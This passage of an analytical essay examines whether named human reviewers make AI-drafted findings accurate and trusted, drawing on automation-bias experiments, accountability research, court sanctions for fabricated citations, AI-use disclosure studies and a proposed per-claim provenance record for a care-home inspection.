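In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no patient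 was at risk.

In a larger experiment that is closer to checking a draft, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answer, people were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources. That is encouraging for drafts with citations, although a question with one short answer is far easier to check than a report with 60 citations.

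Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In one test in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), volunteers answering science questions with an AI assistant relied on it too much in 35% to 37% of the relevant cases and too little in about 41%. Elsewhere in the paper, people who regularly used AI to check facts over-relied on the assistant about as often as less regular users did, so experience alone evidently doesn't teach people when to trust a model.

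According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations stop people from accepting bad advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Responsibility might therefore help by making checking more worthwhile for people who expect to have to defend a claim. It doesn't make checking easier, but a link to the right page of the rust survey would.

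Psychologists have known about the underlying problem since the 1990s. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were completely reliable.

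On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. So warning officials that a model makes mistakes may not help much.

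Students with the aid did perform better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Removing the aid would have led to more errors in total, though fewer of the kind it caused.

In these experiments, the missed events most closely resemble omitted evidence. An engineer who searches an archive herself might come across the inspection report, but she may stop looking once she has a model's list. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad instructions, but not less likely to miss events. If this carries over to drafts, a second reviewer who reads the same draft and the same sources is a poor safeguard against omissions. It would be better for the second reviewer to search the archive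 without seeing the draft.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell which is which. He also argued that promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and lets its leaders blame a front-line worker when the system fails.

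Green proposed putting the burden on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff could oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted the system.

Much of the research behind Green's first objection concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. An official can't look up the answer to a prediction, but she can open the surgeon's report that a draft cites, so Green is probably too pessimistic about citations. His argument is stronger for the overall judgment that Ruth can do desk work, and for evidence that a draft leaves out.

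His second objection applies even if reviewers catch some errors. An official who finds half the mistakes in a draft improves that draft. But if the agency bought the tool only because she would check its output, the fair comparison is between the corrected drafts and the decisions the agency would have made without the tool.

His demand for evidence would also be easy to meet for AI-drafted findings. An agency could plant errors, including missing letters and misread reports, in a few hundred invented files and count how many its officials catch at their normal pace. If they caught one in five, the agency could hardly claim that their signatures protected people like Ruth.

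### Whether having to answer makes people check

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this directly in 2000, using a similar simulated flying task. They told some participants that they would have to justify their performance, either overall or in one specific respect. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer bad instructions. Participants accountable for other things, such as how quickly they responded, didn't show the same benefit.

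This is the best experimental support for the idea that responsibility improves accuracy. It also gives employers reason for caution, because an official whose manager asks only how many files she closed is accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

Results with professionals were weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Professional pilots already have licences and lives at stake, so an experimenter's request to justify themselves may have added little pressure.

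In a wider review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when it reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

- has views they don't know;
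- cares about accuracy;
- is interested in how they reach the judgment rather than in a particular result;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

When some of these conditions are missing, people may put their effort elsewhere. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment that tested three predictions and supported them all. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view. People who don't know, and haven't yet committed themselves, consider more sides of the question. People who have already taken a position spend most of their effort defending it.

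*Do the Right Thing* reports that when researchers simulated a meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led advertising agency staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A researcher in the field told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

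Signing an AI-drafted finding meets few of these conditions. Ruth's official reads a complete argument for stopping the payments before she has formed an opinion. If her manager is known to want payments stopped, she also knows which answer will please him. Once she has signed, any question about the surgeon's report is also about a position she has taken. She could then spend her effort explaining why the report supports her after all, and a model would help her do it.

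Courts come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A lawyer knows before she starts that a well-informed judge may question her authorities and an opponent wants to find mistakes. Lawyers still file briefs that cite invented cases. One likely reason is that some believe their software has already checked the citations, so they don't expect questions about them and don't look for errors.

The research suggests a better arrangement than a signature at the end. Before the engineer opens the draft, the city could tell her that an outside engineer will pick five claims at random and ask her what is in the source for each one and why that is enough to support it. She wouldn't know which claims he would choose or what he thought of the bridge, so her best preparation would be to read everything. He could also ask what she had searched for that the draft didn't mention.

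Nobody appears to have tested this with language models. Skitka's participants watched gauges that gave an immediate and correct answer, while reading a rust survey is slower and less certain. A useful experiment would give reviewers drafts with planted errors of each kind and randomly assign each reviewer to sign the draft, expect questions about it, or do neither. If the researchers recorded which sources the reviewers opened, they could tell whether accountability made reviewers check more, read better, or just spend longer polishing their justifications.

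### Whether sanctions have reduced fabricated citations

When the first well-known case of ChatGPT inventing precedents reached a New York court in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. By May 2025, when Charlotin's database listed 116 cases, 20 of them from that month, he thought this hope had been naive (Willison, 2025).

The numbers have grown much faster since. Vaquill AI, a legal AI company, reports in its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) that the database held 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from American courts. By the company's count, American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Vaquill AI and Charlotin both have a commercial interest in the subject. Charlotin reports in *AI Hallucination Cases* offering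 a reference checker developed from the database.

Some judges have come close to saying that sanctions don't work. A federal appeals court wrote in March 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, points out that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

But the counts can't show whether responsibility makes lawyers more careful, because they also depend on how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file and how often opponents catch fabricated cases. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1% contain a fabricated case, and a fifth of those lead to a published decision, which adds 200 decisions to the database. The next year, fear of sanctions halves the rate to 0.5%, but lawyers file 300,000 such briefs, and opponents who have read about the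 problem catch twice as large a share. The database then gains 600 decisions, three times as many as the year before, even though each brief is half as likely to contain a fabricated case.

The database was never meant to measure that rate. It covers decisions in which generative AI produced false content, and some in which a court only suspected it. Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so a recent change in lawyers' habits would take time to show up in the data.

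People who represent themselves are a possible comparison group for lawyers, since they have no licence to lose and are less likely to hear about other people's penalties. If professional sanctions were working well, lawyers might account for a shrinking share of the cases. Based on Legal Reader's total of 526 American cases for 2025, the lawyers' share that year was about 39%. Based on Vaquill AI's figures, it is about 40% across the whole database. The share has not visibly fallen, but this is weak evidence because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other litigants.

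In science, it is too early to say that sanctions have failed, because hardly anyone has faced them. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. ArXiv began banning authors in May 2026, nine months after the last data in Zhao's audit. Badalova and Mayr report that the Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers accepted to its ACL conference when it checked the final versions in 2026. Many authors still weren't checking their citations, but we can't tell from this whether there would have been more such papers without the publicity.

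A fair test would start from a random sample of briefs or papers, including those nobody had complained about. Researchers could compare courts that introduced a penalty with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change, and estimate how many briefs in each court had used AI. Cost is no longer an obstacle to a first pass, at least for papers, since Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper.

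The researchers would also need to read some of the sources, because the number of fabricated citations can fall even when the claims are no better supported. A lawyer who fears a fine for inventing cases can use a program to check that each case in her brief exists, then file the brief without reading any of them. In one Oregon case, lawyers who had been caught deleted the fake citations but left the statements of law those citations were supposed to support.

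## Whether visible responsibility makes findings more trusted

Even if a named person catches few errors, people may be more willing to accept a finding when they know who is responsible for it. That would increase the finding's *perceived legitimacy*, the extent to which people think it deserves acceptance, whether or not they are right. This differs from *normative legitimacy*, which a finding has if it does deserve acceptance, for example because the proper authority reached it by a fair procedure and on good evidence.

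Ruth's trust in her benefit decision may not match how carefully an official reviewed it. She might accept a courteous letter signed by an official who never opened the surgeon's report. She might also reject a sound decision by an official who read her whole file, once she hears that a model drafted the letter.

Experiments on AI disclosure measure perceptions. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) defines legitimacy as the perception that someone's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate, and trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. If a label lowers trust in a finding, the finding may still be just as sound.

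### How rarely authors disclose AI use

Scientific papers almost never disclose AI use, so readers rarely have a disclosure to react to. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Almost all of these policies allowed AI if authors disclosed it, and only 27 journals banned it. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

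He and Bu then obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. They used a program to search the papers for terms such as "ChatGPT", and a language model to classify each passage as describing AI help with writing or AI use in the research itself. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

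To compare this with actual use, they estimated how much AI-written text the journals were publishing. Language models favour certain adjectives. If an adjective has frequency *h* in human abstracts and *a* in AI-written ones, its expected frequency in a mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)h+\alpha a,$$

where α is the share of AI text. Suppose a word appears 1 time per 1,000 human abstracts, 21 times per 1,000 AI abstracts and 5 times per 1,000 abstracts in a journal. Then α is 0.2. He and Bu chose the α that best fitted all the adjectives together. For early 2025 it was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which works out at roughly 17%.

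He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. That is more precise than their method allows, because α describes a large group of abstracts and can't identify individual papers. It also can't distinguish drafting by a model from grammar correction, which some journals don't ask authors to report. The search for disclosures covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it would have missed statements in cover letters. He and Bu also don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some authors may have had no rule to follow.

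These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if the search missed nine disclosures out of ten, the true rate in early 2025 would have been about 4%, still far below 17%.

It is less clear whether the policies encouraged anyone to disclose. Two-thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with a policy, which is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference, since about 70% of all the journals had one. AI-written text also increased about as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

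Newspapers seem no more open about using AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) attributes at least some AI-written text to 1,453 of 34,608 writers and reports that disclosure was very rare.

### What honesty costs

Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In an early experiment described by Mirończuk, Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 American lay people about a researcher who delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. When the researcher used the model, participants found the delegation less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects, and expected the results to be less accurate.

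Some of this preference is reasonable, since a student can answer questions about her work. But participants didn't know whether the researcher had checked the model's output, so they may have assumed that she hadn't. They were also not scientists or editors, who might have judged the researcher differently.

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found the same effect more widely in *The transparency dilemma*. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently placed less trust in someone who admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This held however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

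In their later article, Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the penalty. They give the example of a human resources manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may think that this isn't how people normally hire, that she is avoiding effort and responsibility, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgment. Schilke and Reimann describe these as concerns about typicality, commitment and authenticity. People raised all three in written interviews. The results of an experiment and a replication were consistent with a sequence in which disclosure lowers each of these perceptions in turn, and then trust.

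If that explanation is right, part of the penalty should fade as AI becomes normal in office work. The worries about effort and judgment may last longer, and they are closer to what a signer is responsible for. The manager could reasonably answer them by explaining which applications she read herself. The experiment doesn't prove the order of the causal steps, though, because the researchers controlled whether she disclosed her AI use but not what people thought of her commitment.

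Readers' comments are consistent with this. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 144 responses were about lost credibility or expertise and 103 were about a lack of human effort. One participant, told that AI had written 70% of a text, complained that there was "barely any effort to proofread".

Some experiments find no penalty for labelling content as AI-generated. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and Yang, who labelled both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content as AI-generated. The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the content was. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports in its title that such labels don't make messages less persuasive.

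These results are compatible with Schilke and Reimann's, because trusting a person differs from believing what she says. A councillor who learns that a model drafted the bridge report may think less of the engineer and still believe that the bridge is safe. Trust in the engineer matters more to an institution worried about its reputation, while belief in the finding matters more to the people who walk across the bridge.

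The penalty also gives authors an incentive to hide their AI use, although Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust in someone whom a third party exposes. Suppose that disclosure costs an author *D* points of trust, exposure costs her *E* points, and the chance of exposure is *p*. If she cares only about her reputation, hiding pays when

$$pE<D.$$

If *D* is 10 and *E* is 20, she does better by hiding as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Since software can't reliably detect AI-written text, a careful author's chance of exposure is probably much lower. A journal can threaten harsher penalties for exposure, but it may achieve more by reducing what honest authors lose.

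### Why journalists hide it from colleagues

Concealment also happens within organisations, where it can interfere with checking. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, interviewed 27 managers, editors and reporters in Chinese newsrooms. Many used AI for everyday tasks but treated this use as private. One reporter said she felt as though she had "cheated on an exam", even after rewriting the model's draft. Another compared using AI to ghostwriting for corporate clients, which he said was common in Chinese journalism, though nobody discussed it openly. He wouldn't tell his "old-school" editor that he had used AI even to organise interview notes, because the editor would think he wasn't taking the job seriously.

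An editor who knows that a model summarised an interview can ask for the recording. If the reporter hides the model's use, the editor has to check everything more closely or risk missing a mistake. Some of those interviewed worried about this extra work. One manager described the difficulty as two black boxes, because editors don't know what the reporter asked the model or how the model arrived at its answer.

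The same manager also saw an advantage in leaving AI use unofficial. If a reporter uses AI privately and something goes wrong, the newsroom knows whom to blame, but if it has published a policy, the reporter can say he was "just following the policy". Others thought, with some justification, that this arrangement let organisations shift risk onto individuals, especially junior staff. A newsroom that knows its reporters use AI, provides no rules and blames whoever makes a mistake creates the conditions for a moral crumple zone.

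These interviews were with early adopters of AI in an industry under political pressure, so they don't show how common concealment is elsewhere. But the motive also exists outside China. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) found that workers saw the ability to remove signs of AI from their output as proof of expertise, and that they shared less of what they had learned about using AI.

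Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which people hide how they work and see only their colleagues' finished products. Ye thinks concealment is a reasonable response when people lose credit for being honest, and proposes channels for disclosing AI use without immediate punishment. Such channels would suit a newsroom or an engineering firm, where the editor or manager needs the information more than the public does. The newsroom would still have to be able to punish a reporter who discloses that he never checked the quotations, because otherwise reporters could use disclosure to pass the checking to someone else.

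### Whether it helps to say that a person checked

Most of these experiments vary whether an author used AI. The case for visible responsibility depends instead on whether readers trust an AI-drafted text more when somebody has checked and adopted it.

Indirect evidence suggests that visible responsibility may make findings more trusted. Altay and Gilardi found that people thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports Altay and Gilardi's explanation that readers took the label to mean AI had written everything without supervision. If they are right, telling readers about the supervision should increase trust.

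Prajod and colleagues came close to testing this. They showed 40 people short articles on politics and lifestyle, all produced with ChatGPT. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. Half then read articles with a one-line disclosure, such as a statement that AI had largely generated the text, and the other half read articles with a longer disclosure that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors or a journalist had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded six people who had overlooked a disclosure.

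| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed, with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Asked to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The statement about human review evidently didn't keep trust from falling, and readers of lifestyle articles trusted the detailed version least. But the experiment can't show that the statement itself did harm. The detailed disclosure was also longer and included more about the AI's role, and either could have put readers off. Everyone saw the articles without disclosures first, so boredom or growing suspicion could have affected the later answers. With only 34 people in the analysis, the overall fall in subscriptions could also be due to chance.

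In interviews, people said they valued the parts of the detailed disclosure about responsibility. They saw the address for reporting errors as a step towards accountability, and some wished the one-line version had included an assurance of human approval. About two-thirds preferred the detailed disclosure, although it had made some of them less inclined to subscribe.

Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short disclosures, because these don't appear to reduce trust. That is sensible advice for keeping subscribers, but it is less suited to helping readers judge how far to rely on an article, since the longer disclosure gave readers more to judge it by and led more of them to ask for the source. Most participants said they looked at sources out of interest in the topic, so the extra requests don't necessarily show distrust. For a bridge report or a benefit decision,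 a disclosure that led people to open the sources would be useful even if it lowered their trust.

Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* advised ten newsrooms that were trying out disclosures to explain what human oversight they had kept. Each newsroom wrote its own text, so differences in readers' reactions could come from the wording, the placement or the story. In a medical study by Shekar and colleagues, quoted in Glessmer (2025), labeling an answer "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly improve how people rated it.

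Readers may trust a finding more if they can check it themselves than if they are told that somebody else has checked it. *Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) studied reactions to news labelled as AI-generated. According to Prajod and colleagues, readers trusted these articles less even though they rated them as accurate and fair, but listing each article's sources reduced the loss of trust.

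A direct test would vary only what people are told about how a letter was checked. Researchers could give people a letter that stops a benefit and tell all of them that AI drafted it. One group would learn nothing more, another would read that "an official" had reviewed the letter, and a third would get the official's name and telephone number. A fourth would also learn which documents the official had opened. Half the letters in each group should contain a serious error that a careful reader of the file could find. This would show whether a name makes people accept good decisions more readily, or makes them accept bad ones too. Running the test in a court or benefits office would be better still, because readers of a lifestyle article have little to lose by trusting it.

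### What authors should have to disclose

Even people who favour disclosure disagree about how much of it to require. Mirończuk describes an influential proposal by Resnik and Hosseini, who divide uses of AI into three groups:

- Disclosure is *mandatory* if the use is intentional and substantial, meaning that AI produces evidence, analysis or content that affects a study's conclusions, or directly shapes the text.
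- It is *optional* for uses whose importance depends on the context, such as editing, finding references, brainstorming or getting feedback on existing ideas.
- It is *unnecessary* for incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase.

This spares authors from reporting every punctuation fix and keeps trivial disclosures from obscuring important ones. It also fits the results of a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, in which more than 90% considered AI acceptable for editing and translation under at least some conditions.

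The bridge report shows a weakness in the optional group. Asking a model to find inspection reports looks like finding references, but if the model missed the one on the cracked weld, that would affect the conclusion more than any rewriting could. Resnik and Hosseini could reply that such a search belongs in the mandatory group, but the engineer doesn't know what the search missed. A safer rule would require disclosure whenever an author relies on a model's search being complete.

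Journals differ on what AI use authors must disclose. Yan and colleagues report that Wiley, a large publisher, requires disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but exempts basic spelling and grammar corrections. *JAMA* asks authors to report the tool, its version and developer, the date and purpose of use, and the content affected. Albert, of *Statistics in Medicine*, thinks authors should disclose every level of AI use and distinguish their own intellectual contribution from the model's. Glickman said that a bare statement that the authors used AI gives an editor little information.

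Mirończuk's objection applies to all of these rules. A sentence such as "I used model X to suggest citations" reports an activity but leaves open whether the author has authorial warrant for the claims that rest on those citations, even if it includes the version number and date. Full disclosure also doesn't guarantee quality. Minge Xie, who co-edits a statistics journal, described a submission that openly used an AI-generated study design and simulation. It looked complete but lacked depth.

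Disclosure still helps reviewers know where to look, and it helps researchers find the affected papers if they later discover that a model made systematic mistakes. The objection is to treating disclosure as a substitute for a person vouching for the claims. In their own paper, He and Bu list the models they used and what for, including some polishing of the language. They also say that they verified the text the models had refined and take full responsibility for it. California's rule for police reports similarly requires an officer to disclose AI use and to verify the facts.

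### When a name earns more trust than the checking

A statement that somebody checked a text is easy to write. In Prajod's experiment, the news outlet was fictional, and the researchers used the articles with the most AI-written text as ChatGPT had produced them, except that they sometimes deleted a paragraph. Participants still read in the detailed disclosure that human editors had reviewed the final version. This was legitimate in an experiment, and the researchers debriefed everyone afterwards. But participants could not tell from the page whether the review had taken place, and readers of a real newspaper can't either.

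Shekar's study suggests that people can trust an answer more when it is attributed to a professional, regardless of its content. Participants rated AI-generated medical answers as highly as doctors' answers or higher, yet placed more trust in answers attributed to a doctor. This habit is sensible if a doctor wrote or checked the answer, but dangerous if a company can get the same trust by paying a doctor to approve hundreds of answers an hour.

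Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI-drafted benefit decisions are wrong. One official catches eight of the errors and sends out the other 92 letters, of which about 2% are wrong. Her colleague catches only one and sends out 99, of which about 9% are wrong. If both officials sign in the same way, a reader has no reason to trust one official's letter more than the other's, although the colleague's is about four times as likely to be wrong.

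The name could then do harm, because if it reassures Ruth, she is less likely to ask for her file or appeal. Her appeal may be the only chance left to discover that the draft left out her doctor's letter. An agency might also see fewer complaints after it starts naming officials and conclude that its decisions have improved.

Hiding the official's name would be a poor solution, because Ruth needs somebody to question. The agency could instead give her information that is hard to fake, such as a list of the documents the official opened and the score the official's office got on a test with planted errors. Publishing a low score would probably make people trust the agency less, with good reason.

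Some people will trust a machine's draft without any human name on it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 users of an AI system for reviewing research literature rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. After only a short time with the system, 22 of them chose one of the two highest ratings on a five-point scale. For readers like these, the official's name matters more as a reminder that they can still ask her what she read than as reassurance.

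## How to record who made, checked and adopted each claim

A *provenance record* shows where each piece of evidence and each claim came from and who or what handled it. An outsider needs one to see which documents a signer opened, because the signature doesn't show that.

Suppose an inspector examines a care home whose staff must check residents' medication four times a day and log each check. If nobody logs a check, the home's system enters "none recorded". The inspector's software collects 100 days of the log, or 400 entries. It links 12 of them to the claim that staff missed checks, cites three of those, and drafts the sentence "Staff missed medication checks on 4 March, 19 March and 2 April". It infers from this that the home has no reliable system for checking medication.

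The entries for 4 March and 2 April do read "none recorded". The entry for 19 March reads "due 20:00, completed 22:40", so staff did that check, but late. The inspector signs the report anyway, and the local council stops sending new residents to the home. In the published report, the reference to 19 March looks as valid as the other two.

### What other fields record, and why

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by a method that others can repeat. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of four organisations that publish such reviews: Cochrane and JBI (health care), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under this position, a review's authors remain accountable for its methods and findings, including the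 decision to use AI. They must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", for instance about which studies qualify or how certain the evidence is, but they generally needn't report help with spelling. They name the tool, its version and the date, and explain what they used it for, why it suits this review, its limits and how they verified its output. Readers can then judge whether the tool weakened the method.

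The position is based on the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), which first appeared in September 2024, according to slides on the National Academies website. RAISE also covers toolmakers, who should publish tests of their products, and organisations, which Cochrane says should monitor their own use of AI.

Reviewers justify a tool in the protocol, the plan they write before starting, and may need to try it on their own material before using it. An inspection agency that followed this rule could have tried its software on a few logs containing late checks, and might have found the fault before it reached a report. But these rules mostly concern tools and stages of work, so a reader would learn that software had selected the log entries, but not necessarily whether anybody had opened the one for 19 March.

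The rules for American intelligence analysts come closer to covering individual claims. Congress demanded better standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to the National Intelligence University. The main directive, ICD 203, is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts have to separate what their sources report from their own assumptions and judgments. They also explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, acknowledge significant contrary information, and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

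ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, while confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that heads has a 50% chance. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

ODNI's companion directive, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires a citation whenever a judgment or confidence level depends on a source. Analysts cite the most original suitable source, with a page number where available, and keep a copy of anything unstable, such as a web post, for at least a year. This lets readers find the sources and judge their quality. But analysts may not add background references solely to show how widely they searched. That saves busy readers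 time, but the care home needs to know what the software searched and what it set aside. Agencies also remove the sourcing before releasing a report to the public, so outsiders can't check the report. The home needs the sourcing so that it can check the software's findings.

According to Federal News Network, another standard has covered how analysts cite AI tools since December 2024. Pangea Research explains in its guide that the standard treats these tools as sources, so a citation needs details such as the model version, prompt and settings. That makes sense for a program that identifies trucks in satellite images, because the analyst relies on the program's judgment. But the source for the events of 19 March is the log, and citing the software would take the reader a step further from it.

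Another problem for people who investigate war crimes online is that somebody may delete or alter a video before the trial. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, gives them common standards. To use such material in court, lawyers must typically establish that it is authentic and show its *chain of custody*, which Mehandru and Koenig define as information linking everyone who possessed the material and indicating how long they had it. The International Criminal Court requires the chain in chronological order, together with the source's identity, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. Consistent methods also help judges assess how well the investigators worked.

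In the care home case, the agency should keep an unaltered copy of the log and a record of who exported it and when. Otherwise the home could quietly change an entry, or accuse the agency of changing one. An intact chain of custody would show that the entry for 19 March is genuine, but not that it supports the claim.

### A record for a single claim

Stoyanov and Ilieva propose that researchers keep an *epistemic record* of what the AI contributed, what people inspected, how they decided and who took responsibility. They want researchers to write it as they work, because a record written afterwards may give a plausible derivation that nobody followed. Jing adds that the record should separate facts, model output and human interpretation, and state who can withdraw a conclusion.

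The table combines these proposals with the requirements from the other fields. It shows the record for the medication claim as it stands when the inspector signs.

| Field | Entry when the inspector signs | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Staff missed medication checks on 4 March, 19 March and 2 April | Software drafts it; the signer settles the wording |
| Exact passage | 4 March and 2 April: "none recorded"; 19 March: "due 20:00, completed 22:40" | Software |
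| How it was found | Search of the digital log only: 400 entries, 12 mapped to the claim, 388 set aside | Software |
| Contrary evidence | Blank | A person, with suggestions from software |
| Inference | Three missed checks show that the home has no reliable system | Software drafts it; a person accepts or rewrites it |
| What the machine did | Version 4.2 selected the entries and drafted the claim and the inference | Software |
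| Who checked what | A colleague opened 4 March and 2 April; nobody opened 19 March | Software logs what people open; they write what they concluded |
| Who adopted it | The inspector, on 12 June | The signer |
| Confidence | "High" | The signer |
| How to challenge or withdraw it | The home can write to the regional manager, who can withdraw the claim | The agency |

The home's manager can find the error by comparing the first two rows, without knowing how the software works. The other rows help explain how the error went unnoticed. The colleague skipped one of the three entries, and nobody looked for opposing evidence.

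An inspector could fill in every row without really checking the evidence. An outsider can't test a note like "Reviewed carefully", but can compare "19 March was a late check, so I removed it" with the log. Someone who reads the evidence for a long report will usually leave a few specific notes like that, reject a source, or put a question to the home. Such notes could also serve as evidence at Ye's ownership checkpoints. If an inspector never leaves any, her drafts may just be very good, but an outsider would have reason to open some of the sources she approved.

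### Correcting the finding

The inspector has to correct the claim, because she adopted it. Her colleague is responsible for the two entries he opened, and for the third if she asked him to check all of them. The agency should tell the vendor about the fault and look for other reports in which version 4.2 counted late checks as missed.

Deleting the reference to 19 March isn't enough, because the record shows that the software mapped nine more entries to the claim. The inspector opens them and finds that two read "none recorded" and seven record late checks, so over the 100 days staff left 4 checks unrecorded and did 8 late.

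The home can still dispute that "none recorded" means "missed". Suppose the manager produces a paper sheet on which a temporary nurse signed for the check on 2 April, when the home's tablet was broken. The record shows that the software searched only the digital log, so the inspector can't reply that she had already considered the paper sheets. That leaves three unrecorded checks. The home can also argue that 3 unrecorded and 8 late checks out of 400 don't show an unreliable system. Whether they do may depend on which drugs were involved, since a delay of nearly three hours matters more for some than for others.

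The agency still needs to correct its report, even though the draft and the new count both have three missed checks. Only 4 March is on both lists, and the home can't find out what went wrong on the other two days if the report gives the wrong dates.

Jing argues that a withdrawn conclusion should no longer circulate at its original strength, but that readers should still be able to see what changed and why. The agency should therefore mark the first version as withdrawn, give the reason, and notify the council that stopped sending residents. Jing also points out that naming a responsible person doesn't correct anything if that person has no authority to revise or withdraw the judgment. This is why the last row of the table names the regional manager rather than a complaints address.

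The 388 entries that the software set aside could include more missed checks, so they matter to the residents as well as the home. If ten of them showed missed checks, a random sample of 40 would include none of those ten about a third of the time. A simple program can search all 400 entries for "none recorded" and compare the due and completion times in the rest, so the agency doesn't need to sample. Nurses' free-text notes can't be checked this way, and somebody would have to read far more of them.

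### Which entries need a person

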